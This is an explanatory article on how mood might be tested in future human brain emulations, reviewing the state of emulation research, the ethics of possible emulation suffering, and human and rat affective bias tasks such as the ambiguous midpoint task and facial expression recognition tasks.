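# Testing mood in human brain emulations with affective bias tasks, reward tasks and self-report

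## Why a human brain emulation might need mood tests that do not rely on speech

A human brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person does. Nobody has built one yet. The person whose brain is scanned is called the donor. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a description of the method by Anders Sandberg, who pioneered the ethics of brain emulation. In his description, researchers would scan the structure of a brain in detail, write software that models its physiology, and run the software on suitable hardware, so that the model has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain.

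If someone builds a human brain emulation, the early versions may well be faulty, and a fault could leave the emulation in low mood. We usually find out how someone feels by asking, but an emulation with damaged language might be unable to answer, and one with damaged insight might answer sincerely and be wrong. Mood tests that do not rely on speech are of interest for this reason. Psychologists already have several, largely because they faced the same difficulty with animals.

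Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, whatever happens inside it. An emulation gives the same outputs because it runs the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. If the diarist was depressed, the model will write like a depressed person, but its writing will not be evidence of any state of its own. An emulation's words would be better evidence, because they would have the same causes as the donor's words, but only if the emulation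 works properly.

### How far off a human emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the same report, list the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation": nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the connections between them down to single synapses (a connectome), a diversity of cell types, neurons modelled at least as simple firing points, and time steps short enough to follow the firing. The list does not include neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that changes how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models still largely omit it. Most antidepressants act on serotonin, noradrenaline or both, so a model could meet the minimum and still lack much of what changes a person's mood.

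Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly with about 140,000. A human brain has some 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and human proofreaders had checked 104 of them in the original release. Recording neurons' activity is further behind than mapping their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. If they are right, the builders of a human emulation would have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do. Nobody could check the finished emulation neuron by neuron against its donor either, and much of the checking would have to be based on behaviour.

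Size is less of an obstacle. The same report describes work by Lu and colleagues, who ran a network of 86 billion model neurons with wiring estimated from brain scans in blocks three millimetres across. After training, the network's predictions of how participants would rate emotional images correlated at 0.655 with the actual ratings. This result is not evidence about whether the model has a mood, because it concerns predictions of other people's reactions. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany is preparing a simulation at the scale of the whole human brain. The team has shown that a network could be scaled up on its supercomputer to match the cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but the planned simulation is not yet running. In the same article, Thomas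 Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, cautions that the simulations researchers can make at the size of a brain are not simulations of the brain.

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems made the announcement that drew the most attention. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual fly body in a physics simulator, and the body produced several behaviours. A video showed the fly wandering over sand in search of banana and stopping to groom. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human.

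Objections followed within days, some of them from Eon's own advisers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had advised the company not to claim an uploaded fly without very good evidence and who asked to see the publication. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success, and Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* rejected the claim. Philip Shiu and colleagues had already published the basis of the brain model in *Nature* in 2024. The new part was the link between brain and body, which Eon had not released when The Decoder reported the claim, so outsiders could not tell how much of the walking and grooming came from the brain model and how much from the link.

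The neuron count is also borderline, at about 90 per cent of the fly's total. That is right at the threshold the full report sets for a "whole brain", but below the 95 per cent in the web summary. (Shiu is a co-author of that report and holds equity in Eon, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose.) On the public evidence, the critics were right. Eon showed a connectome-based model driving a body, which is interesting but still some way from a copy of a fly.

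Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a different sort of model, a predictive model of the human brain to be built from ten campaigns of brain imaging. The first campaign records people while they watch scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), published on 2 November, reports that data collection is expected to take five years and that questions remain about whether the model is feasible and useful. Imaging of this kind does not resolve single neurons, so the model would be a simulation in the sense above, however well it predicts.

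In a review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that copying one person's brain is limited more by measurement than by computing power (summarised in September in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). A practical model would have to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistical estimates for larger ones, and the person's own MRI scans. A human emulation built this way would copy some of the donor's brain and fill in the rest with averages. Whatever made the donor prone to low mood, or protected them from it, might be in the part that was filled in.

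Dates for the first human brain emulation are only informed guesses. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, January 2026), a researcher who had spent a year on the question found it plausible that readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades rather than the next few years.

### Why anyone should care about its mood

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. BioEdge quotes his rule of thumb that we should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that a human emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's, and that even someone who doubts that emulations feel anything should assume that they do.

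In the same article he suggests that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. It might be unethical to switch them off, and it is unclear whether the makers could store them and try again. Carboncopies also sees an ethical problem in developers discarding imperfect emulations as they select among models. Anyone who had to choose between running, pausing and repairing a damaged emulation would want to know whether it was miserable. Gizmodo quotes a harsher warning that the first machines to meet the minimal conditions for conscious experience would have all kinds of functional deficits, would feel them, and would have nobody on any ethics committee to speak for them.

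One serious objection, which Chomanski takes from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, is that consciousness might depend on the physical makeup of neurons, for instance on how they convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that copies the brain only at the level of whole neurons might feel nothing. This lowers the odds that an emulation suffers, but not to zero, and leaving someone in unnoticed misery would be much worse than wasting effort on software that feels nothing.

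Philosophers have also proposed a strategy stricter than a presumption, called Access, Monitor, Prevent (AMP). Under AMP, developers may create an advanced digital system only if a series of small steps could turn a normally functioning human into that system without changing how the whole functions. A thought experiment supports this condition. Suppose that surgeons replace a brain's neurons with equivalent chips, a few at a time, and that the finished chip brain has very different experiences, seeing green where the person saw red. Then some small replacement in the series must make a large difference to experience. Swapping those parts back and forth could make the colour flip repeatedly while the subject, whose functioning never changes, kept insisting that nothing had happened. That is hard to believe of a rational mind, so the chip brain's experiences are probably much like the human's.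 Having secured this access to the system's experiences, developers monitor its functional states and keep it out of any that carry the functional markers of suffering, which include spoken reports, other behaviour, and whatever signatures of suffering neuroscience finds in the brain.

AMP suits brain emulation better than any other route to digital minds, but its guarantee does not cover faulty emulations. The human at the start of the series must be a conscious, rational adult with no cognitive impairment or psychiatric disorder, and an emulation that lacks language or insight has no such counterpart. AMP would forbid anyone to make such an emulation deliberately, but if someone made one by accident, AMP would give no way to tell what it experiences. The proposal leaves open the possibility of including humans with impairments in the comparison, but only where other people have some independent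 way of knowing what those humans experience.

AMP's defenders also reject purely behavioural criteria, because people can suffer without showing it and because researchers can check behaviour against introspection only in humans. A mood task is a behavioural criterion, and the reason to trust it is that clinical researchers can compare patients' scores with what the patients say. That comparison supports using the task on an emulation only to the extent that the emulation resembles those patients.

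Checking an emulation's mood once, at start-up, would not be enough, because an edit, an update or a bug could shift it at any time. Sandberg points out, in another passage that Chomanski quotes, that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states. A useful test would therefore need to keep working when repeated.

### Faults that could hide low mood, or imitate it

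No human emulation exists to supply a record of typical defects. The following are guesses from human neurology and from the weak points of present models:

- Impaired language: the emulation understands "How are you feeling?" but produces only scrambled words, like a person with aphasia after a stroke.
- Impaired insight: it says it is fine, and believes it, though it has given up everything the donor enjoyed. Neurologists use the word anosognosia for unawareness of one's own deficit when brain damage is the cause.
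- Impaired perception or movement: it cannot tell a smile from a grimace because its visual system is too coarse, or it knows which key to press and presses it late.
- A missing or crude simulated body: no signals arrive from a stomach, so a question about appetite has nothing to refer to.

Hormones and other body-wide signals are likely to be a problem for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues include them among the inputs an emulation needs from its body, and observe that modellers do not yet routinely connect brain models to bodies and environments.

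Faults in an emulation can conceal low mood by impairing language or insight. Bad engineering can also cause slow movement, a flat voice or indifference to food, which would look like symptoms to an observer using a depression checklist.

### The terms, and why animals come into it

Low mood is a lasting negative emotional state, and clinical depression is its severe form. Anhedonia is reduced interest in, pleasure from or response to things that used to be rewarding, as when a keen gardener loses interest in gardening. The two often occur together, but a person can have either without much of the other. An affective bias is a tendency to notice, remember or interpret things as more negative or more positive. Mood can shift this tendency. For example, when a friend walks past without a greeting, one person assumes the friend was lost in thought, while another assumes a snub.

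Perception research distinguishes response bias, a tendency towards one answer whatever the evidence, from discriminability, which is how well someone tells two things apart regardless of that tendency. Suppose parents lie awake listening through a wall for their crying baby, and a neighbour's cat sounds similar. Over a few weeks, the baby and the cat each cry ten times. An anxious parent gets up for all ten of the baby's cries and eight of the cat's. A weary parent gets up for two of the baby's and none of the cat's. Both are right twelve times out of twenty, so they tell the sounds apart about equally badly, but they have opposite biases. A third parent, who gets up for nine of the baby's cries and one of the cat's, has much better discriminability and little or no bias. A poor model of hearing would reduce an emulation's discriminability, whereas low mood might change its bias, so a test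 that gives only the number of correct answers could fail to distinguish the two.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A value near 1 means that people keep their relative positions, and a value near 0 means that the first score does not predict the second. Low reliability is a serious defect in a test meant to follow one individual over time, because a changed score may be noise.

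Rats cannot fill in questionnaires, so animal researchers built tasks in which mood affects the animal's choices. Human versions followed, which let researchers study the same drug or the same stress in both species. In the most relevant human tasks, a person assigns an ambiguous cue to one of two learned categories, sorts briefly shown faces by emotion (where the animal parallel is looser), or tells apart two similar stimuli when correct answers to one of them earn more rewards. Depression rating scales depend on a patient's answers or an observer's judgement, but a rat learns the rules of its task from reward alone. Human participants usually get some instructions, but the task itself takes few words or none, because the subject only has to perceive something, learn what it leads to, and choose. Those abilities can fail too, so an emulation with poor sight or clumsy hands could get a bad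 score for reasons unrelated to mood.

Brain emulation researchers have asked for roughly this type of test, but to check an emulation's accuracy rather than its welfare. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard evaluation criteria, and they want future criteria to cover embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of neural activity. Apparently no one has published a proposal to use mood tasks for this purpose. The case for applying them to emulations is extrapolated from clinical evidence, and nobody has run such a test on an emulation.

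## Judging ambiguous cues

Harding, Paul and Mendl published the first judgement bias test for animals in 2004. Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*. Rats learned to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another, to avoid a burst of white noise. The researchers then played tones of intermediate pitch. A rat that pressed promptly was treating the tone as a sign of food, while pressing late or not at all counted as pessimistic. Rats kept in unpredictable housing, to put them in a negative state, pressed more slowly at the intermediate tones and tended to press less often. According to the review *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition*, the slowing appeared at tones close to the food tone, so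 the rats seemed to expect less food rather than more noise.

Researchers have since used judgement bias tests in more than 200 animal studies. Davidson and colleagues report that meta-analyses find fairly small effects in the predicted direction. There are exceptions, such as *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity* (Parker, Paul and colleagues, 2014), which found more pessimistic answers in the control rats than in the rats with unpredictable housing. But the control rats also behaved more anxiously in two standard anxiety tests, so the unexpected result may be due to the housing rather than the task. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, distinguish between an animal model, which puts an animal into a state, and a behavioural test, which measures the result. When an experiment gives the opposite of the predicted result, it can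 be hard to tell whether the model or the test failed.

Another weakness of the original design is that a rat that doesn't press might expect white noise, or might just be sluggish or not very hungry. Hales, Robinson and Houghton (2016), in *Diffusion Modelling Reveals the Decision Making Processes Underlying Negative Judgement Bias*, used a version that requires a press either way. One tone meant that pressing one lever would deliver four food pellets, and the other tone meant that pressing the opposite lever would deliver one. In each test session the rats heard the two trained tones and a midpoint tone 40 times each. Half of the midpoint tones were at 4,999 Hz and half at 5,001 Hz, which a rat cannot tell apart, and each had the same correct lever and reward as the nearer trained tone. As far as the rat could tell, the midpoint was rewarded at random. Hales and colleagues did this because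 rats would otherwise learn over repeated sessions that the midpoint never brought food, as starlings had in a similar experiment.

Undisturbed rats chose the four-pellet lever for about half of the midpoint tones. A drug that causes anxiety made rats choose it less often, but 15 minutes of restraint in a tube made no difference. Three weeks of daily restraint and isolation lowered the rats' scores relative to their own baseline, and the scores were still down three weeks after the stress ended. This part of the experiment had only five rats in each group, and the difference was clear only after the researchers allowed for each rat's baseline.

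### The human version

The ambiguous midpoint task copies this design. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024) used circles in place of tones. Each circle size, large or small, is paired with one key (Z or M) and one reward ($1 or $4). For example, the large circle might be paired with M and $4, and the small circle with Z and $1. In each of 20 training trials, the participant sees one circle for a second and presses a key. The correct key always wins the reward, and a wrong or late press brings a timeout of just over three seconds.

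The main task has 120 trials. The large circle appears on 40, the small circle on 40, and a medium circle exactly halfway between them on the other 40. The instructions are to press the key for whichever trained circle is closer in size. The medium circle is equally close to both, so the computer treats M as correct on half of the medium-circle trials and Z on the other half, and gives the reward for that key if the participant presses it.

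The score, written p(high|mid), is the share of medium circles for which the participant pressed the high-reward key. Someone who presses it for 16 of the 40 scores 0.4. A lower score means a more negative bias.

Researchers usually treat 0.5 as neutral, and Aylward, Hales and colleagues (2019), in *Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans*, call it the optimal rate. But participants would earn more by pressing the high-reward key more often. At the midpoint, that key pays $4 half the time, or $2 on average, while the low-reward key averages 50 cents. A participant who cared only about the total would always press the high-reward key unless they were more than 80 per cent sure that they were looking at the small circle. Group averages in the studies below are only about 0.4 to 0.6, so people mostly seem to follow the instruction to judge the size, with at most a slight preference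 for the bigger reward.

### The drift diffusion model

The score alone doesn't show how a person arrived at a pessimistic answer. Psychologists try to infer this from the choices and reaction times together, using the drift diffusion model of quick decisions between two options. The model treats a decision as a walk between two boundaries, one for each answer. The walk begins at a starting point somewhere between them. At each moment, a little new evidence and some random noise move it up or down. When it reaches a boundary, the person gives the corresponding answer.

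Suppose that the upper boundary stands for the high-reward key. The model has four main parameters:

- The starting point is where the walk begins. If it is nearer the lower boundary, the person is expecting the small reward before any circle appears.
- The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the walk. If it is negative at the midpoint, the person is reading the medium circle itself as the low-reward one.
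- The boundary separation is how much evidence the person needs before answering. Wide boundaries make for slow, careful decisions.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the circle and moving a finger. An emulation with slow simulated hands should have a long non-decision time, provided that it still meets the deadline.

If the walk starts halfway between the boundaries, the chance of a high-reward answer is

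P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^(−av/s²))

where a is the boundary separation, v is the drift rate and s is the amount of noise. With no drift, the chance is exactly one half. With negative drift it is lower, and widening the boundaries lowers it further because the noise has more time to average out.

A score of 0.4 can also arise without any drift, if the walk starts 40 per cent of the way up from the lower boundary. Reaction times distinguish the two cases. A person whose walk starts nearer the low-reward boundary gives low-reward answers faster than high-reward ones, whereas someone with negative drift and a central starting point takes about equally long to give either answer.

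In people, the evidence favours drift over starting point. Aylward and colleagues found a lower drift rate at the midpoint in people with mood or anxiety symptoms, and no difference in starting point. Davidson and colleagues found that drift fell as anxiety scores rose, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. One of Aylward and colleagues' two methods made part of the result inevitable, because it used a simplified model with no starting point. Any bias in the choices had to appear as drift in that model, and drift correlated with the plain score at more than 0.98. The fuller model is better evidence because it allowed the starting point to vary.

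In rats, by contrast, chronic stress increased the distance from the starting point to the four-pellet boundary, as if they needed more evidence that a large reward was coming, and left their drift rate unchanged. The lower dose of the drug made drift more negative, but the higher dose changed the distance instead. Humans and rats in a presumed bad state therefore make similar choices, but it is less clear that they do so for the same reason.

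### What the human studies found

Aylward and colleagues gave the task to 30 unmedicated people who met criteria for a mood or anxiety disorder in a clinical interview, and to 47 people without symptoms. The rewards were £1 and £4. Both groups were right more than 93 per cent of the time on the trained tones of 500 and 1,000 Hz, so both could tell them apart. At the 750 Hz midpoint, the people with symptoms gave the high-reward answer 42 per cent of the time (standard deviation 14), against 53 per cent (standard deviation 17) in the comparison group. In a session with 40 midpoint tones, that is about 17 high-reward answers against 21.

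The difference between the groups is sizeable, but their scores overlap a lot. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a person with symptoms has about a 69 per cent chance of scoring lower than a person without them. A score of 0.42 is only about one and a half times as likely to come from someone with symptoms as from someone without, and even a score of 0.25 is only a little over twice as likely. Someone answering at random, with no leaning either way, would score between about 0.35 and 0.65 in most sessions.

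In a second experiment, 47 people without symptoms did the task both while at risk of an electric shock and while safe. The threat raised their anxiety ratings from 1.6 to 4.9 out of 10. Their midpoint scores were a little lower under threat, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and a Bayesian analysis favoured neither an effect nor its absence. Aylward and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have hidden an effect, since nearly all of these people had already done the task once. They also point out that brief restraint had not affected the rats' responses. A test of low mood should respond to lasting distress and not to a passing fright, but this experiment is too inconclusive to show that the midpoint task does so.

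The link with depression looks weaker in larger samples. In *Association Between a Directly Translated Cognitive Measure of Negative Bias*, Daniel-Watanabe, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) tested 990 people online, using tilted lines instead of tones. Scores fell as self-reported depression rose, but the correlation was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between people. Anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and unusual experiences had weaker links with scores and explained nothing more once depression was in the analysis. The gap between people who reported severe depression and people who reported almost none was 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the 0.73 that Aylward and colleagues had found.

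Davidson and colleagues registered their plan in advance and tested 516 people with striped patches that leaned very slightly left or right. People with higher depression or anxiety scores gave fewer high-reward answers, but the two scores were so closely correlated (0.81) that the researchers could not separate their effects. The effect was again small. Each extra point on the depression questionnaire went with a drop of about 0.003 in the task score, so the expected difference between someone with no symptoms and someone with the maximum of 24 points was about 0.07. The gap between men (0.63) and women (0.56) was just as large. Scores on a pessimism questionnaire had no detectable link with the task, so "pessimistic" is best read as describing a type of answer rather than the person.

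Davidson and colleagues suggest that the bias may occur mainly in people with clinical disorders, and so be diluted in samples of the general population. That would explain the strong result in the interviewed patients. It fits less well with the small gap in Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues' study, where 170 people reported severe depression, although online questionnaires are a poor substitute for a clinical interview. I expect the true effect to be between these two results, and Aylward and colleagues' figure to be somewhat high because their sample was small.

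Money might also be too abstract a reward. Rats work for food, while people in these tasks play for sums they mostly never receive. *Using Primary Reinforcement to Enhance Translatability of a Human Affect and Decision-Making* (Neville, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the money with apple juice and cold salty tea, delivered through tubes into the participant's mouth. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots while holding down a key. Holding it for two seconds brought juice if the dots were drifting in one direction and salty tea if they were drifting in the other. Letting go early brought neither. On the ambiguous trials only 1 or 2 per cent of the dots moved together, so the direction was very hard to see. Every ten trials, participants marked how they felt on a grid.

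Participants reported feeling better when a larger helping of juice was on offer and when recent outcomes had beaten their expectations, but people who felt better were no more inclined to hold on. With 31 people in the analysis, none of them selected for low mood, the study could easily have missed a correlation as small as Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues' −0.13, so it provides little evidence about depression. It does show a practical problem with using drinks as rewards. Participants valued juice less as they filled up on it, and after about 20 trials the prospect of juice mattered less to them than the prospect of salty tea. This made them more cautious, so in the task's results, having had enough juice looks rather like pessimism.

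### Whether the score is stable

Pike and colleagues tested 58 people from the general population twice, at least 14 days apart. The correlation between the two sets of midpoint scores was 0.48, which is moderate by the usual conventions. That is good enough for comparing large groups but poor for following one person. If scores vary as much as in Aylward and colleagues' comparison group, about one untreated person in 20 would change by 0.34 or more between sessions, in either direction. That is three times the gap between people with and without symptoms, which severely limits what a change in one emulation's score could show.

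The diffusion model's parameters were generally no more reliable than the plain score. A person's parameters from the first session did not predict their choices in the second significantly better than the group's average parameters did. Pike and colleagues conclude that researchers without modelling expertise can use the plain score.

People are much more consistent within a single session. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues split each person's midpoint answers into random halves and found a reliability of 0.92. Their task used lines rather than circles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the instability arises between sessions. Some of it may come from real changes in mood, which Pike and colleagues could not check because they gave their mood questionnaires only at the first session. People may also settle on a rule early in each session, such as calling the medium circle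 "small", and use a different rule next time.

Pike and colleagues also had to exclude one participant because the model could not handle the data. That participant never chose the high-reward key for the medium circle, which is the most pessimistic score possible. Anyone testing for severe low mood would need an analysis that works with such scores.

### Other reasons for a low score

In some versions of the task, caution about risk could plausibly explain the responses instead of mood. In the original rat test and in the juice experiment, one response avoids all punishment, and a cautious subject will favour it whatever their mood. In the version with two rewards, neither key is safe, because a wrong answer on either wins nothing and brings the same timeout. If the odds are even, the high-reward key is the better bet even for a cautious subject. Caution could matter only if the subject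 already thought that the circle was probably the small one. Davidson and colleagues mention risk-taking as a possible influence on their results, partly because men tend to take more risks and scored higher. Their task also paid a reward for either correct answer, so I doubt that risk explains much of the difference.

A person's attitude to money is harder to dismiss. Someone who doesn't care whether they win $1 or $4 has no reason to favour the high-reward key. The average score in the two large online studies was nearly 0.6, and a depressed participant who had merely lost interest in the bigger prize would drop towards 0.5. That would be anhedonia, which is worth detecting but differs from expecting the worst. Indifference cannot push a score below 0.5, however, and Aylward and colleagues' patients averaged 0.42, about three standard errors below it. A score well under 0.5 therefore needs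 some other explanation. An emulation might score 0.5 only because it has no use for money.

Measuring the value of the reward separately would help. The rat study *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task* fitted a model that estimates how much an animal values a reward and how likely it thinks the reward is. The study also included a second task, in which the rats had to press a lever more and more times for each sugar pellet. A human equivalent would show whether someone who scores low still wants the money.

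The subject may also just prefer one key. When Davidson and colleagues piloted their task, many participants favoured either Z or M regardless of the picture, so the researchers swapped the high-reward side halfway through. Pike and colleagues kept the same keys in both sessions. A lasting preference for one key would then look like a lasting bias, so their reliability of 0.48 may overstate how consistently the task measures bias.

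The middle cue can also seem closer to one extreme than the other. If three circles have radii of 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, the medium one is halfway by radius, but its area is closer to that of the small circle. People who judge by area will tend to call it small. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues switched from circles to lines partly because circles vary in both radius and area. Even with lines, scores depended slightly on which line was paired with the high reward. Researchers can balance such effects across a group by giving half the participants the opposite pairing. With a single subject, they would have to test that subject on both pairings.

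Repeated testing complicates matters further, because the subject may work out that the midpoint pays at random. Anyone who realises this and wants the money should start pressing the high-reward key every time. Their score would then rise from session to session and look like recovery from low mood. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues found that people with higher IQ scores gave more high-reward answers, perhaps because some of them had worked this out, though there are other possible reasons. Reaction times might reveal this learning. In Aylward and colleagues' study, people took longer to respond to the midpoint tone than to the trained tones. A subject who had learned to treat the midpoint as a third cue with its own best answer should stop hesitating over it.

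## Recognising emotional faces

In the ambiguous midpoint task, people first have to learn what each circle stands for. Tasks with emotional faces don't need this training, because nearly everyone already knows what a smile or a scowl means. A faint expression is also ambiguous in itself, so one person may see a smile where another sees a neutral or sad face. Depressed patients tend to read expressions as more negative, or less positive, than healthy volunteers do, according to Hales, Stuart and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents*. An emulation should have its donor's knowledge of faces, so it could start without training, provided that its vision works and it still understands the answer options.

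### The facial expression recognition task

The facial expression recognition task (FERT) has 250 trials and takes about 20 minutes. On each trial, a face appears on a screen for half a second, and the participant presses one of seven keys, labelled happy, sad, fear, anger, disgust, surprise and neutral. Participants are told to answer quickly as well as accurately.

Martens, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Catechol-O-methyltransferase activity does not influence emotional processing in men*, describe how software makes the pictures by blending a photograph of a neutral face with one showing an emotion at full intensity, in steps of 10 per cent. A face at 10 per cent sadness is hard to tell from a neutral one. The set has four examples of each of six emotions at each of ten intensities, plus ten neutral faces, for a total of 250 pictures shown in random order.

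Healthy people make many mistakes on this task. In Martens and colleagues' study, 74 healthy men recognised about two thirds of the happy faces, but only 42 to 52 per cent of the angry, disgusted, fearful and sad ones. Romano, Vosper and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of the P1vital® Faces Set for Use as Stimuli*, tested 61 people with no history of mental illness on two sets of photographs. Happy faces were again the easiest, at 74 per cent, and fearful faces the hardest, at 51 per cent. Participants mostly called faint expressions neutral, often mistook fear for surprise and disgust for anger, and rarely called a face happy when it wasn't. Accuracy stopped improving at 60 per cent intensity in one set and at 80 per cent in the other, so a tester would need to compare an emulation's results with norms for the same pictures.

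### What the scores measure

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of an emotion's 40 faces that the participant recognised. It has an obvious flaw, which is that someone who pressed "happy" on every trial would get 100 per cent for happy faces. The unbiased hit rate corrects for this:

unbiased hit rate = (faces of that emotion recognised / faces of that emotion shown) × (correct uses of the label / all uses of the label)

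Suppose a participant recognises 30 of the 40 happy faces and presses "happy" 36 times in all. The unbiased hit rate is 0.75 × 30/36 = 0.625. Another participant also recognises 30 happy faces but presses "happy" 60 times. Their accuracy is the same, but their unbiased hit rate is only 0.75 × 30/60 = 0.375.

Sarrazin, Suen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive bias in brain and behaviour*, turned the FERT into four measures of positive bias. Each is the logarithm of a ratio between the positive emotions (happiness and surprise) and the negative ones (fear, anger, sadness and disgust). Three of the measures compare how well or how fast the participant recognises the two kinds of face, using the unbiased hit rate, the reaction time, or the hit rate divided by the reaction time. The fourth is the misclassification score:

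misclassification score = ln (wrong positive answers / wrong negative answers)

A wrong positive answer is one in which the participant mistakenly called a face happy or surprised, whatever emotion it showed. Suppose someone gives 20 wrong positive answers and 60 wrong negative ones. Their misclassification score is ln(20/60), or −1.10. If their eyesight worsens and both kinds of error double, the score stays the same. If instead their eyesight stays the same and their mood lifts, they might give 30 wrong positive answers and 50 wrong negative ones. The total number of errors is unchanged, but the score rises to −0.51. The score therefore measures response bias rather than perception, as long as poor perception increases both kinds of error by the same factor. A fault that made smiles look like sneers would lower the score even if response bias hadn't changed.

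A score of zero doesn't mean someone is unbiased, because there are four negative keys and only two positive ones. Someone who pressed keys at random would average 60 wrong positive answers and 120 wrong negative ones, for a score of about −0.69. Martens and colleagues' healthy men gave between two and three and a half wrong negative answers for every wrong positive one. An emulation that couldn't see the faces and guessed would therefore appear slightly more cheerful than a healthy man.

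In *Negative bias in encoding and recall memory in depressed patients*, Ramli, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a different index of response bias, calculated for each emotion separately:

bias = [y(1 − y) − x(1 − x)] / [y(1 − y) + x(1 − x)]

For happiness, y is the share of happy faces that the participant called happy, and x is the share of all other faces that they called happy. The index runs from −1, for someone very ready to see happiness, to +1, for someone very reluctant to see it. The participant who pressed "happy" 36 times called 6 of the 210 other faces happy, so their index is 0.74. The one who pressed it 60 times called 30 of them happy, so their index is 0.21.

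### The happy-to-sad morph task

A shorter task uses only two of the emotions, happiness and sadness. In *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?*, McKenzie, Bone and colleagues (2026) used 15 pictures of a face that changes in equal steps from very happy to very sad, with a neutral face in the middle. Each picture appears for 500 milliseconds, then a masking image for 250 milliseconds. The participant presses C for happy or M for sad, and the next face appears only after they answer. They see all 15 faces three times in random order, which takes about five minutes. The score is the number of faces they call happy, from 0 to 45.

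Seven of the 15 pictures show some happiness, so someone who called those seven happy and the rest sad would score 21. McKenzie and colleagues' participants, who had recovered from depression and were taking antidepressants, averaged 18 at the start of the study (standard deviation 4.8). This is equivalent to calling six pictures happy, which suggests that a typical participant called even the faintest smile sad. The study had no comparison group of people who had never been depressed, so this may be due to the photographs rather than the participants.

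Guessing is a problem here too. A subject who couldn't see the faces at all would call about 22 or 23 of them happy, more than the average participant does. Testers could detect the guessing from the answers to individual pictures. A subject who sees well will call the broadest smile happy and the saddest face sad nearly every time, and will switch somewhere in between, while a guesser's answers will show no such switch. The point where a subject switches reflects their bias, and the sharpness of the switch reflects their discriminability. As in the midpoint task, a preference for one key would also distort the score, so testers should swap the keys partway through.

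### The nearest test in rats

The closest animal counterpart is the affective bias test, in which rats dig for food in bowls of different materials instead of judging faces. Emma Robinson's group at the University of Bristol developed it, and *Rapid-acting antidepressant drugs modulate affective bias in rats* (2024) describes the current procedure. Over four training sessions, a rat learns that each of two materials hides food. The reward is always the same size, but the rat learns about one material after a drug or another treatment that alters its mood, and about the other in its normal state. The researchers then offer both materials together 30 times, with food placed in them at random, and count the rat's choices. A rat that picks the material it learned about after the treatment only 10 times out of 30 seems to remember it as the worse one.

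The rats must first show that they can do the task. In *Differences in how NMDA antagonists modulate negative affective biases in male rats* (2026), each rat had to choose the rewarded material six times in a row within 20 trials, then show in a separate check that a difference in reward would shift its preference. Such checks are sensible for any subject that might be faulty.

Drugs can also alter a bias after the rat has formed it. Stuart, Butler and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Neuropsychological Mechanisms May Explain Delayed- Versus Rapid-Onset Antidepressant Efficacy*, gave rats an anxiety-causing drug before some training sessions, and the rats later avoided the material they had learned about in that state. When given before the choice test, ketamine, which relieves depression within hours in some patients, weakened this avoidance, but venlafaxine, a conventional antidepressant,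 did not.

The rat test is a fairly loose parallel to the face tasks, because the rat compares two memories, whereas a person doing the FERT labels a picture in front of them. Hales and colleagues list a closer human match in their 2014 review, the finding that depressed people recall fewer positive words than negative ones. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (2026) pairs the rat test with a task in which people respond to cheerful words and ignore gloomy ones, or the reverse. The morph task is more like the judgement bias test in form, since both present something halfway between good and bad.

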